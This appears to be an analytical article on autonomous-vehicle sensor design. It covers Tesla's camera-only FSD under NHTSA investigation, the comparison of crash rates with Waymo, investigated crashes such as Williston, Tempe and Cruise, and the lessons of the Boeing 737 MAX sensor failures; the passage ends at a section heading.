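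Nine known crashes is a small number for software that has driven more than 16 billion kilometres (*5 млн км без единой аварии*, 2026), but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for fog, dust or glare, because no public figure shows how much of that distance was driven in those conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD active, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

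### How a camera can tell that it cannot see

Software can check for signs of a degraded image, such as low contrast or a bright patch around the sun. But fog over an empty road can look nearly the same as fog that hides a stopped lorry. Radar could reveal the lorry, but a camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to show that its cameras are failing.

The self-check and the object detector therefore tend to fail together. Suppose the detector misses a vehicle ahead in 2% of foggy approaches, and the self-check fails to detect the fog in 10%. If these failures were independent, the car would miss the vehicle and give no warning in two of every 1,000 foggy approaches. But if the self-check fails in half of the cases where the detector misses the vehicle, because both rely on the same washed-out image, that number rises to ten.

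A camera-only car can check how well it sees in some ways. If its map shows a sign gantry 150 metres ahead and the cameras cannot find it until it is 40 metres away, visibility is probably close to 40 metres. The car can also use the date, time and direction of travel to predict when the sun will shine into the lens. Once it knows how far it can see, it can choose a safe speed. With 50 metres of visibility and the same reaction time and braking as before, that is about 40 miles an hour. Relying on a single modality makes the problem harder but not insoluble, and the nine crashes are evidence only about Tesla's solution.

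Tesla also has to decide how readily the software should raise an alarm. Suppose visibility is poor in ten of every 1,000 hours of driving. A check that catches 90% of those hours and wrongly flags 5% of the clear ones would flag nine hours of poor visibility and about 50 clear hours. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A less sensitive check would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hours of poor visibility.

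NHTSA is investigating this trade-off. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, the agency asked about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they had caused more missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but a yellow alert with no chime is easier to overlook, which matters when the driver is the only backup.

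### The update and the "Radar Saves Us" document

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but Tesla did not claim that it would have prevented them.

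In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but said the available crash data raised concerns about both the original system and the updated version. The agency is also looking at another change, "direct photon-counting", which is a way of using the cameras' data. In its summary of the investigation's first phase, NHTSA cited Tesla's April 2025 claim that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Better image data could help with glare, because some detail may survive in a picture that looks white, but it would help much less in thick fog.

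The July letter drew attention mainly because it named an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already supplied the document in response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The agency now wanted the messages, test records and safety assessments connected with it, and an explanation of how it related to changes in the software. According to the letter, the document appears "particularly relevant" to those changes and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system.

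Electrek acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown but says it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That guess is reasonable, but the title is poor evidence for it. The document could cover many kinds of driving or only a few unusual cases, and it could date from before or after Tesla dropped radar. NHTSA's description is better evidence that the document matters, because the agency's investigators have seen it. Even if the document shows that radar sometimes helped, it doesn't follow that Tesla's old, low-resolution radar would have prevented these nine crashes.

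Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of them, including the one about the radar document. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

No public version of Tesla's answer about the document appears to exist. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that an earlier Tesla response was entirely confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still treated the investigation as open.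 No recall or other decision from the investigation appears to have become public by December 2026.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's first answer is that a person was supposed to be supervising. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". This is a serious point, since a driver can usually see fog or glare through the windscreen without an alert from the car.

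But NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements about FSD, including Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed either claim would have less reason to take over in fog.

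Drivers also become less attentive when the car usually drives well without their help. In the October crash, a driver hit a parked police car on a closed motorway in California. Digital Trends reports that he told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far connects the crash with poor visibility. Driver supervision cannot serve as a safeguard in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

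Tesla has begun releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says adapts better to bad weather. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports Tesla's claim that a new part of the vision network improved the rate of safety-critical driver interventions 25-fold, but notes that Tesla has not disclosed how it calculated this. The new version may well be safer than the one in the nine crashes, but without the calculation, the figure is weak evidence of how much safer it is or whether any of the improvement was in fog.

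Tesla publishes crash figures. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives one major collision (one in which an airbag deployed) for every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD active. Tesla estimates that American drivers in general have one every 699,000 miles, which makes FSD look seven or eight times safer. Teslas driven by hand with automatic emergency braking and similar features had one every 2.1 million miles. Compared with those cars, FSD looks 2.4 to 2.7 times safer.

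The comparison with other Teslas is fairer because the cars are similar, but drivers choose when to use FSD and may use it on easier roads or switch it off in bad weather. Drivers also correct some of FSD's mistakes before they cause a crash, so the FSD figure measures the driver and the system together. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter, based on a Reuters investigation, that called Tesla's statistics "misleading and incomplete".

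*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, claims that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could have risen even if the software had improved on every type of road.

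We can learn little about crashes in fog from an overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over some distance, two of them in fog, while FSD had 24 over the same distance, six of them in fog. FSD would have fewer than half as many crashes in total but three times as many in fog. Tesla's figures could therefore be accurate and NHTSA's concern still justified.

### The robotaxi figures

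Driverless robotaxis show more directly what the two designs can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Tesla published its first safety report on its robotaxis in October 2026. The cars had driven 3.11 million miles since January without a human supervisor in the car, with no injuries or airbag deployments, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four crashes that deployed airbags over the same distance.

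| Drivers and source | Miles | Event counted | Events per million miles | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, insurance institute | About 50 million | Crashes that met the study's criteria | 1.28 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| People, insurance institute | Not given | The same | 4.06 | Not given |
| Tesla robotaxis, Tesla | 3.11 million | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
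| People, Tesla's estimate | The same 3.11 million | The same | About 1.3 | Not given |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts. They account only for chance and assume that crashes happen independently at a steady rate. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. Tesla's count of zero gives a less precise estimate. A fleet with a true rate of 1.2 airbag crashes per million miles would average 3.7 such crashes over the distance Tesla drove, but would have none about one time in 40.

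If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right, its result favors the company. A fleet that crashed as often as people would have had only about a 2% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an airbag crash. But that distance is far too short for comparing two good fleets. A fleet with a true rate of 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles would have about a 54% chance of having none over that distance, and a fleet with twice that rate would still have about a 29% chance.

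The figures also don't show that Tesla's zero is better than Waymo's 1.28, because they count different events. The two estimates for human drivers, 4.06 and about 1.3, differ by a factor of three, and much of that gap probably comes from what each source counts. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That figure covers a narrower class of crash than the institute's 68%, so the two don't contradict each other.

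Poorly chosen figures can just as easily make Tesla look bad. NHTSA has 43 reports of crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in its file on automated driving systems. Dividing them by 3.11 million miles gives almost 14 per million, nearly 11 times Waymo's rate in the institute's study. But the 43 include crashes with a safety monitor aboard, while the 3.11 million miles exclude trips with one. Most of the crashes were also very minor. The median speed before the crash was one mile an hour, and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). In one case, a pickup truck ran into the back of a stationary Tesla.

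The 43 reports also contradict the Russian article's headline claim that the robotaxis had driven five million kilometres "without a single accident". Tesla's own claim was about injuries and airbags. Its figures leave out the Cybercabs (its purpose-built robotaxis) that it tests with a steering wheel and a driver, two of which had crashes with minor injuries in September 2026.

### Why these rates do not isolate the sensors

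Even with matching definitions, the two fleets' crash rates would reflect much more than whether the cars have lidar and radar. Waymo's advantage over human drivers appears to vary by city. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that it is widest in Phoenix, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin, so comparing its crash rate there with Waymo's across all its cities would partly measure differences between the cities.

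The two fleets also drive on different roads within a city. Tesla keeps its driverless service to slower streets in limited areas, and none of its 43 reported crashes happened on a highway. Waymo has carried passengers on freeways for some of its history. Higher speeds make a crash more harmful, but freeways have no pedestrians or crossings, so it is hard to know which fleet's roads made any given type of crash less likely.

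Weather matters most to the dispute about sensors, but neither set of figures is broken down by weather. If Tesla's robotaxis stay parked in fog, as its terms allow, we can't use a perfect record to judge how their cameras perform in fog, because a crash rate per mile leaves out the trips that the service turned down.

Supervision, maps and software differ as well. The companies may use remote staff in different ways, and Waymo's detailed maps and separate check on each planned path could prevent crashes that have nothing to do with lidar. Waymo also has years more experience running cars without drivers. If it has fewer crashes, any of these differences could be the reason.

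Late reports and withheld details make the crash record harder to interpret. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (October 2025) that it was auditing numerous crash reports the company had filed several months or more after the crashes. Late reports make recent totals look too low. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its four Cybercab crashes involving test drivers as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault or what the system did.

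### What a fair test would hold constant

Waymo has not offered a controlled comparison between two versions of the software trained with equal effort. Both versions would have to drive on the same roads, in the same weather, and in the same model of car carrying all three kinds of sensor, with one version using only the cameras. They would also need the same computing power, driving data, map, speed limits and rules about when a person may intervene. An independent body would then classify every crash without knowing which version had been driving.

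Crashes are too rare for this to give a quick answer, so the low-visibility test should begin on a closed track. The team would place a stopped car or a pedestrian dummy ahead of each version in clear air, fog, dust and low sun. They would record whether the car stopped in time, how far away it detected the hazard, and how long before reaching the hazard the software detected that its view was impaired. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of this information, including detection distances in fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answers could show how far its cameras can see in those conditions, but not how much a radar would add.

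The designers would also have to set both versions to brake unnecessarily at the same rate. Otherwise, a version that braked more readily could miss fewer cars and seem to have better sensors. Suppose that, with false alarms equal, the camera-only version missed the stopped car in 2% of foggy approaches and the other version missed it in 1%. The designers would need about 2,300 approaches with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. This is laborious but possible, whereas waiting for enough real crashes in fog would take far longer and put people at risk.

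## When vehicles with several kinds of sensor still chose wrongly

A crash rate doesn't show which step of the driving software failed, but investigators can sometimes trace a single event from the sensor readings to the brakes. The five events below all involve vehicles with more than one kind of sensor. The evidence on them is uneven. Federal investigators completed reports on the crashes in Williston and Tempe, while a firm hired by Cruise produced the technical account of the Cruise crash in San Francisco. The NTSB has not published final findings on Waymo's school-bus violations, and Waymo itself gave the fullest account of the trouble during the San Francisco power cut.

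### A lorry across the road: Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its lanes. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour and went under it, which sheared off the car's roof and killed Brown. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was controlling steering and speed. The automatic emergency brake was on but did not activate, and the car gave no warning. Brown did not brake or steer, although the two drivers could have had about ten seconds to see each other. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total.

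The car had a forward-facing camera and radar. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports that the camera's chip, Mobileye's EyeQ3, classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. It also reports that engineers had designed the radar system for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla, and the trailer was crossing. The emergency brake needed agreement from both sensors. According to the NTSB, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, but only if the radar detected it too.

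Such a rule limits false alarms. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Trouble With Semi Trucks & Another Shakeup Of The Autopilot Team* (2019) that if software never ignored radar echoes, the car would slam on its brakes for an overpass. In Williston, though, the two sensors were less independent than their different physics would suggest, because the designers of both systems had concentrated on detecting the back of a vehicle ahead. Both could therefore fail at once when a trailer crossed the car's path.

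A more dramatic account of the crash, in which the radar detected the trailer and the software discarded the echo, comes from Tesla. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company wrote that June that both Autopilot and the driver had missed the white trailer against a bright sky. Musk tweeted that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign", according to a personal blog, The Silicon Graybeard (2017). This account may be right, but the investigators could not confirm it. The car's log recorded no object before the impact, and the camera images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. The bright sky is also not needed to explain the miss, since a trailer of any colour would have been a poor match for a set of rear views.

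Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers the agency surveyed reported an emergency brake designed for crossing traffic. An NHTSA-sponsored project left such crashes out of its validated tests in 2011, partly because a brake sensitive enough to respond to them might also activate when nothing was wrong. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect.

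A lidar would probably have measured the trailer clearly enough to distinguish it from an overhead sign. Scrapes on the car's bonnet indicate that the trailer's lower edge was only about three feet above the road, far lower than a sign would be. But adding a lidar would have changed nothing if the software required every sensor to agree before braking, and in a majority vote the camera and radar would have outvoted it. It would have helped only if the software let the lidar trigger the brakes on its own.

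Even then, the software would have had little time to react. The car hit the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of the lorry. If the lorry was turning at ten miles an hour, its front had entered the car's path about three seconds earlier, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 78 metres to stop from 74 miles an hour. That would have left the software about 0.7 seconds to react, unless it had predicted the turn.

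The NTSB recommended preventing drivers from using such systems on roads the systems cannot handle, which needs no new sensor. Tesla's manual already told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with ramps instead of junctions, but the software did not enforce this. The board named the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's overreliance on automation as the probable cause, and it criticised a design that let Brown stop paying attention for so long. In 2019 NTSB investigators examined another crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck the trailer of a crossing lorry.

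### Almost six seconds of changing labels: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a converted Volvo, carried far more equipment than the Tesla. The NTSB lists one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, with each type covering all directions, as well as a detailed map of the route. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

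The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never identified her accurately, according to the NTSB findings printed by CollisionWeek. The table draws on the board's documents as reported by Fortune (2019), WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The distances assume a steady 45 miles an hour, the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests.

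| Time before impact | Distance | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 113 metres | Labelled her a vehicle after the radar detected her outside the car's lane |
| Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds | 113 to 24 metres | Changed her label several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | 24 metres | Labelled her a bicycle moving into the car's path |
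| About 1 second | 20 metres | Held back emergency braking |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it began tracking her as a new object and could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path, according to IEEE Spectrum. When the label was "unknown", it treated her as stationary.

Suppose software has tracked a pedestrian for one second as she walks towards the car's path, and she is now five metres from it. From her tracked positions, the software can calculate that she is walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in about 3.6 seconds. If it then changes her label and starts a new record, that record contains one position and no measured movement, so the software has to start its prediction again even though the sensors have detected her throughout.

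The map may have made matters worse. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber's maps recorded road markings, so the software presumably used the map to rule out "pedestrian". A human driver might have expected someone to cross there, because a brick path across the central reservation looked like a place to walk, despite signs against crossing. The city removed the path after the crash.

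By 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to stop, because at 45 miles an hour the car needed about 29 metres and had 24. Hard braking at that moment would still have reduced its speed to about 18 miles an hour, which might have made the impact survivable. Instead the software applied what Uber called action suppression, a delay that its engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The engineers had reason to worry about false alarms, but they relied on the operator as the backup, and the Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television programme during the drive.

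The radar had detected Herzberg long before the car had to brake to avoid her, so another sensor would have added little. A second system that could brake on its own was more promising, and the Volvo came with one, designed to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. According to IEEE Spectrum, it was inactive whenever Uber's system drove, because the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Uber had removed the one check that did not depend on how its software classified objects. The NTSB traced such decisions to an inadequate safety culture at the company, and also cited Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

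### After the collision: San Francisco, 2023

In Tempe the software misjudged a pedestrian before the impact. In San Francisco, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then made its worst mistake, driving on with her underneath.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent's findings deserve some caution because Cruise paid for them and the published version is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes. However, they are unflattering to Cruise, which made a similar admission to regulators in its recall.

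Exponent found that before the impact the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her first, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The robotaxi began to slow a fraction of a second before striking her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

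The software then lost track of her. Most of her body was outside the area where the lidar could detect objects, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side until the car's final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

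In the recall document published by NHTSA, Cruise said that its cars either stayed where they were or pulled out of traffic after a crash, depending on factors such as where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. The car was already in the lane beside the kerb and had little reason to move, but the software had misjudged its position too.

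Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape from another car, because a stopped vehicle blocks traffic and others may run into it. But the software relied on one doubtful classification even though it had other evidence. It had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead and lost her at the moment of a collision. A rule to stay stopped when those two things happen together would have kept the car still without any new hardware.

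The balance of risks also favours staying put. If moving with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is there is below one in 1,000. When a pedestrian disappears during an impact, the chance is far higher than that. A camera under the car or pressure sensors in the bumper might have given more direct evidence, and a company could reasonably add them. But they would have helped only if the software kept the car still after an unexplained reading, and it did not do so when the woman's legs were in view.

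### Stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's problems with school buses also involved what its cars did after slowing or stopping. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October (Michigan Public, 2025). Texas law, like the law elsewhere, requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped. Austin's school district wrote to NHTSA on 20 November that it had documented 19 violations by Waymos since the school year began.

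Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cases in which a car slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. It updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

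The cars' sensors had evidently detected a reason to stop. The software then had the harder task of judging whether that reason still applied. The NTSB describes the lights on one Austin bus as strobing, and software has to compare pictures over time to recognize a strobe. If a strobe is dark for half of every second, a camera that takes ten pictures a second records five dark ones in a row. Software that took five dark pictures to mean that the lights had been switched off would let the car go while children were still boarding. Waymo didn't say in its published explanation whether anything like this happened, but it met the district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

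An extra lidar or radar could not read the bus's lamps, so a radio message from the bus would be more useful. In 2013 the NTSB asked NHTSA to set standards for radio links between vehicles and then require them on new vehicles, and it repeated the request after Williston. A car would still need its cameras for any bus without a transmitter. Schools in Austin and Atlanta made the simpler proposal that Waymo offer no rides during the hours when buses pick up and drop off pupils, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo declined to do this when it announced the recall.

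The repair did not end the violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that the district had recorded five incidents in November, although Waymo said it had already updated its software. On 12 January a remote agent wrongly told a stopped Waymo that a bus was not displaying active signals, and the car drove past. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by then, although Education Week puts the total at 23. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

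These counts are too small to show how much the update helped. Assuming Austin had about 13 weeks of school before the district's letter of 20 November and five between the letter and mid-January, the earlier rate would have produced about seven more violations in those five weeks. At that rate, the chance of five or fewer was roughly one in four. If the update had halved the rate, the chance of five or more was about three in ten. The five extra violations in Ekbatani's count are therefore consistent with either no improvement or a halved rate, but they rule out a complete repair.

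Waymo's comparison with human drivers is harder to check, because it requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars and human drivers each encountered, which a count of violations doesn't show. None of the incidents involved a collision, which is some reassurance. But a child steps into the road at only a small share of stops, so a few dozen violations could easily include no such stop.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged in early 2026 that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. NHTSA evidently had doubts too, since by November it was examining whether the repair had worked. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the precise cause of the violations may remain unknown until 2028.

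### Dark traffic lights: San Francisco, December 2025

The Waymo in Austin drove past a bus because a human gave it a wrong answer. Three weeks earlier, on Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 electricity customers and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymos there ran into trouble because answers came too late. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

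Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that Saturday. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm its choice before it proceeded. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

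A backlog of this kind can build quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and the fleet normally sends five, so hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the queue grows by five requests every minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Waymo published no figures for its requests or delays, so these numbers are only an illustration. The mistake would be to plan staffing as if cars needed help at unrelated times, when one event can leave hundreds needing help at once.

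A Stanford CIS comment on the power cut pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that staff might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. That is difficult if the company's procedures treat every car separately. Waymo could have shared one confirmation that a junction's lights were out with every car arriving there for the next hour. This would have shortened the queue, but any error in the confirmation would have reached all of those cars.

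The cars had already detected that the lights were dark, so more cameras or lidars would not have helped. They lacked information about the area-wide power outage, which would have explained the dark signals. Waymo said it was giving its cars this information so that they could cross more decisively. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

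Sending fewer requests to remote staff should prevent another backlog, but the effect on safety depends on how many of the cars' mistakes the staff had been catching. Waymo has not published that number either. During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over, after the city had urged residents to stay off the streets.

### Where the five failed

In four of the five cases, the sensors supplied information that could have supported a better decision, though in one of them, in San Francisco, the information mattered only after the collision had happened.

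| Case | What the vehicle registered | Where it failed | Would another sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | No recorded detection of the lorry | Recognition, and a rule that both sensors had to agree | Lidar might have, if it could trigger the brakes alone |
| Tempe | Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact | Labelling, tracking and prediction, then delayed braking | Very little |
| San Francisco, Cruise | The woman until the impact, then briefly her legs | Interpretation of the collision and the choice to pull over | Perhaps one under the car or in its bumper |
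| School buses | Enough to make many of the cars slow or stop | The decision to drive on, and in one case a remote agent's answer | A radio message from the bus might have |
| Power cut | Dark traffic lights | Waiting for human confirmation | No, but news of the power cut would have |

Only the Williston crash was mainly a failure to detect something, and that car had a single camera and a crude radar and needed an attentive driver. The vehicles with lidar failed after detection, when software or people had to decide what a detection meant and what to do about it. In San Antonio, too, a Waymo could enter a flooded lane after detecting the water.

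These five incidents cannot show that sensing is a minor cause of crashes, because they were selected from failures of vehicles with several kinds of sensor, and a crash that lidar or radar prevented leaves no accident report. Suppose that cameras alone would have led to 100 crashes through missed hazards, that extra sensors prevented 99 of them, and that bad decisions caused 20 other crashes. Investigators would then trace 20 of the remaining 21 crashes to decisions, although the extra sensors had prevented almost five times as many. The incidents also give no rate for any kind of failure, because nobody has counted how often similar vehicles met a crossing lorry, a stopped bus or a dark traffic light and behaved correctly.

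## What aviation and missile warning learned about making signals agree

Aircraft designers and missile-warning officers dealt with conflicting signals decades before driverless cars carried paying passengers. Investigators have described the failures in detail, and their records help test two claims in the driving dispute: that acting on one signal is dangerous, and that systems that combine signals have failures of their own.

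### One vane and two crashes

An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle at which an aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. The Boeing 737 has two of these sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that turn with the airflow. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a vane indicated too large an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

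The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), from the EU aviation regulator EASA, explains that the MAX remains stable without MCAS but needed it to provide the stability margins that the rules require near a stall. Yet Boeing let MCAS act on data from one vane at a time.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. A review of the aircraft by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), cites the Indonesian investigators' finding that a workshop had miscalibrated a replacement vane and nobody had noticed. The false reading activated MCAS. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 of these cycles before the pilots lost control. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed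 amount, whatever its position, and eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators, the movable surfaces they control directly.

On 10 March 2019, one bad sensor again activated MCAS, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

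Both aircraft had a second vane, and comparing the two would have exposed the error. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a warning when the vanes disagreed, but by mistake the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. A working warning would have helped the crew, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

Boeing had relied on the pilots as the safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. According to EASA, Boeing failed to identify the risk of using a single source because of weaknesses in its safety assessment.

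Leeham News puts more weight on the faulty reset. It argues that a small change would have made a wrongly triggered MCAS harmless. If the software could have pushed the nose down only once, and only a little, the pilots could have corrected it and flown on. This good argument also applies to cars. A single signal may be enough to trigger an action that is small, brief and easy to undo. But the designers have to be right about how small the action is, and Boeing's were wrong. A second signal also protects against that kind of mistake.

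### A repair that can switch itself off

The repair limits both what can trigger MCAS and what it can do. The software now compares both vanes. If they disagree, according to Leeham News, it deactivates MCAS and the wider speed-trim system that includes it. MCAS can give only one nose-down command each time the angle becomes too large, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still raise the nose.

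Suppose one vane reads 5 degrees and the other 25. The software can't tell which is wrong, but it can switch MCAS off, because the pilots can fly safely without it. If the 25 is false, switching off prevents a needless dive. If the 25 is correct, the aircraft loses MCAS just when it would have been useful. Requiring both detectors to fire leads to more misses, but it is the right choice here because false activations of MCAS killed people, whereas the aircraft remains stable if MCAS fails to act.

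Two vanes that were wrong in the same way would still pass the comparison. EASA's reviewers looked for other shared causes of failure and found that a single bundle of wires carried both command and power signals to the stabiliser. Damage to the bundle could have moved the stabiliser without any command. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft returned to service.

The FAA also required more broadly that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. When reviewers found another, extremely remote fault in the flight computers that needed a timely response from the pilots, Boeing added a monitor to stop the resulting false commands automatically.

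After a comparison switches off MCAS, other systems still use the faulty vane's data. A bad vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays. It can also set off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. EASA noted that successive versions of the 737 relied more and more on angle-of-attack data. Its simulator tests confirmed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the crew too much to do.

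### The third source that became five checks

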